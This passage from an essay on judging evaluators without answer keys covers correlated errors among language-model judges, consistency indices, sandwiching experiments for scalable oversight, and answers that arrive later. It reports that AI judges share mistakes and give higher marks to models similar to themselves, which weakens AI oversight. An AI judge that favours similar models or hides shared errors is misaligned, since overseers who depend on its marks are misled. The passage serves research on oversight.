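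independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.1, or about 2.2. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to this overlap. People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

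Newer models don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. On RewardBench they were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors correlated at 0.56. The table works out roughly what accuracy the agreement formula would give judges like these. If two judges are equally accurate, the formula's answer *p̂* satisfies

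(2*p̂* − 1)² = (2*p* − 1)² + 4ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

where the last term is the extra agreement that comes from shared mistakes.

| Judges | Test | True average accuracy | Error correlation | Accuracy from the agreement formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 97% |
| Three frontier models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 91% |
| Five small open models | RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 77% |
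| Five small open models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 80% |

PKU-SafeRLHF contains pairs of replies labeled with human preferences about safety. The three frontier models agreed with one another about as often as independent judges with 91% accuracy would, but they matched the human labels only 71% of the time. The models may share a view of safety that differs from the annotators', and the formula would count the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy.

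Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Among the frontier models that Hossain's team tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and at 0.40 among Google's own models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. A tester who needs independent evaluators might do better to mix strong and weak models, or models and people.

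Shared mistakes also distort the marks that one model gives another, because a judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Across nine judges, models similar to the judge got higher marks even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

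### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between models is better evidence of a correct answer when there are many ways to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between models to pick the best of 12 candidate solutions. This beat having a single model check the solutions, and did best where the models' errors overlapped least. Wrong answers to a competition math problem can scatter over many numbers, so several models that reach the same number have probably solved it. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options, so models can easily agree on one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and the majority vote of 15 models was less accurate (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%).

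One partial repair, from the 2021 work on combining labels, is to calculate each source's accuracy from many trios and take the median, which removes the bias if only a few pairs of sources share errors. On a real labelling task, this raised the F-measure from 64.8 to 68.1, while using the same amount of labelled data gave 71.8. Nearly every pair of language models shares errors, so few trios of models would be free of shared errors.

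*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption and concludes that testers can then only put bounds on accuracy. For example, if two evaluators disagree on 26% of questions with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right on each of those. Their average accuracy is then between 13%, if both are wrong on all the other questions, and 74% + 13% = 87%, if both are right on them. The disagreement rate therefore limits how accurate the pair can be, but even a low rate guarantees almost nothing, because both evaluators may be making the same mistakes.

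Disagreement between AI judges is useful for deciding which cases to send to experts. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), when two AI judges disagreed about an answer, two people disagreed about whether it was correct 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and an expert who saw only the disputed cases would never see those.

### Consistency without correctness

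An editor with only one referee has nobody to compare her with, but can give her the same manuscripts twice. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a score based on this in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). An expert should respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones, so their Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index is

index = discrimination / inconsistency

A common choice is to measure discrimination by how much an evaluator's average scores vary between cases, and inconsistency by how much her repeated scores vary on the same case. In the invented example below, two referees give four manuscripts scores out of ten on two occasions.

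| | Referee A | Referee B |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript 1, sound | 4, 5 | 8, 6 |
| Manuscript 2, sound | 2, 2 | 7, 5 |
| Manuscript 3, flawed | 9, 8 | 5, 3 |
| Manuscript 4, flawed | 7, 7 | 3, 5 |
| Discrimination | 16.3 | 4.5 |
| Inconsistency | 0.25 | 2 |
| **Index** | **65** | **2.3** |

A's index is almost 30 times B's, although A prefers the flawed manuscripts. A program that scored manuscripts by word count would give the same manuscript the same score every time, so its inconsistency would be zero and its index infinite.

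Weiss and Shanteau's index separated experts from non-experts in the two studies they used to demonstrate it. It probably works where training teaches people which features matter, because novices then tend to be both less discriminating and less consistent. The index can't confirm that an evaluator is responding to the right features, so the tester has to assume it. A very low score is more informative, because a referee who can't tell manuscripts apart, or who reverses her verdict at random, can't be judging them well.

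The index is even less useful for an AI judge, because a tester can make one almost perfectly consistent by turning its randomness down.

### Answers withheld from the judge

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed studying how non-experts can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, using questions that experts can answer. Researchers call this *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. It is a way to test *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors can't reliably check by themselves.

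The non-experts work with the model, using the method the researchers want to test, until they settle on answers. The experts don't help them but check the answers afterwards, and the researchers then revise the method and try again. Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported an early experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). According to *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), the participants answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable model, and did better than either they or the model did alone.

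As models improve, it becomes harder for a person using a model to beat the model alone. Suppose an AI adviser is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. Someone who always accepts its answer scores 90%. Someone who catches half of its mistakes but wrongly overrules 6% of its correct answers scores 84.6% + 5% = 89.6%, which is slightly worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging with help from an AI system they know is usually right, and concludes that giving them useful help is not easy. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) reports an experiment that applies the design to people without enough software expertise to specify or check what they want from a model. An expert then compares the final document with what each person intended.

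An editor could use sandwiching to test referees together with an AI critic. She would give number theorists geometry manuscripts that geometers have already settled, let them use the critic, and count their mistakes. This would measure their accuracy with the critic on papers they can't judge alone. To apply that figure to papers nobody can judge, she must assume that experts beyond the limits of their field are in the same position as non-experts inside it. That is doubtful, because the model may make different mistakes on open questions. It may have learned the answers to settled questions, which would help non-experts, but it can't have learned answers that don't exist yet.

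Sometimes an expert can't give the answer but can rule one out. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI system's accuracy from such partial labels. If a question has *k* options and the expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random, a model with accuracy *a* will have chosen that option with probability (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1), so

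*a* = 1 − (*k* − 1) × share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out option

If each question has four options and the model picks the one an expert ruled out 5% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 85%. The estimate will be too high if experts mostly rule out options so implausible that the model would never have picked them.

### Answers that arrive later

The editor can also collect verdicts now, seal them, and score them once somebody proves or refutes the results. Suppose a referee judges 300 of OpenAI's unformalised papers, and a year later mathematicians have proved or refuted 60 of them. If she was right on 48, her accuracy on those 60 is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 89%. These are better gold items than most, because nobody knew the answers when she judged them and she couldn't tell which papers would become test items. An AI judge's training data can't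 have contained the answers either.

The 60 papers are not a random sample of the 300. People find obvious errors first, and mathematicians formalise the results that interest them. The editor can look for signs of this bias by comparing the papers settled early with those settled later. If the referee was right on 27 of the 30 settled in the first six months and on 21 of the 30 settled later, her accuracy is probably falling as the cases get harder, and she may do worse still on the remaining 240. Equal accuracy on both halves would be some reassurance, although papers that stay open for decades may differ from those that take a year to settle.

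Settled papers may also overrepresent flawed ones, because one counterexample shows that a theorem is false, but a year without complaints doesn't show that a proof is sound. Perhaps nobody has read it. If the editor counts every unchallenged paper as sound, she rewards referees who pass everything.

Waiting is a particular problem with AI judges, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the answers arrive. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that people settled after a model's training data ended, which avoids the wait, but fewer such problems exist for newer models.

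When a question is open now but will eventually be answered, such as whether a proof is correct or a drug is safe, the later answer can serve as the answer key. For many judgements, no later event will settle the matter, such as whether a paper was important enough to publish or an essay deserved a higher mark. An editor could count a paper's citations after ten years, but citations measure how much attention it received, some of which came from her decision to publish it.
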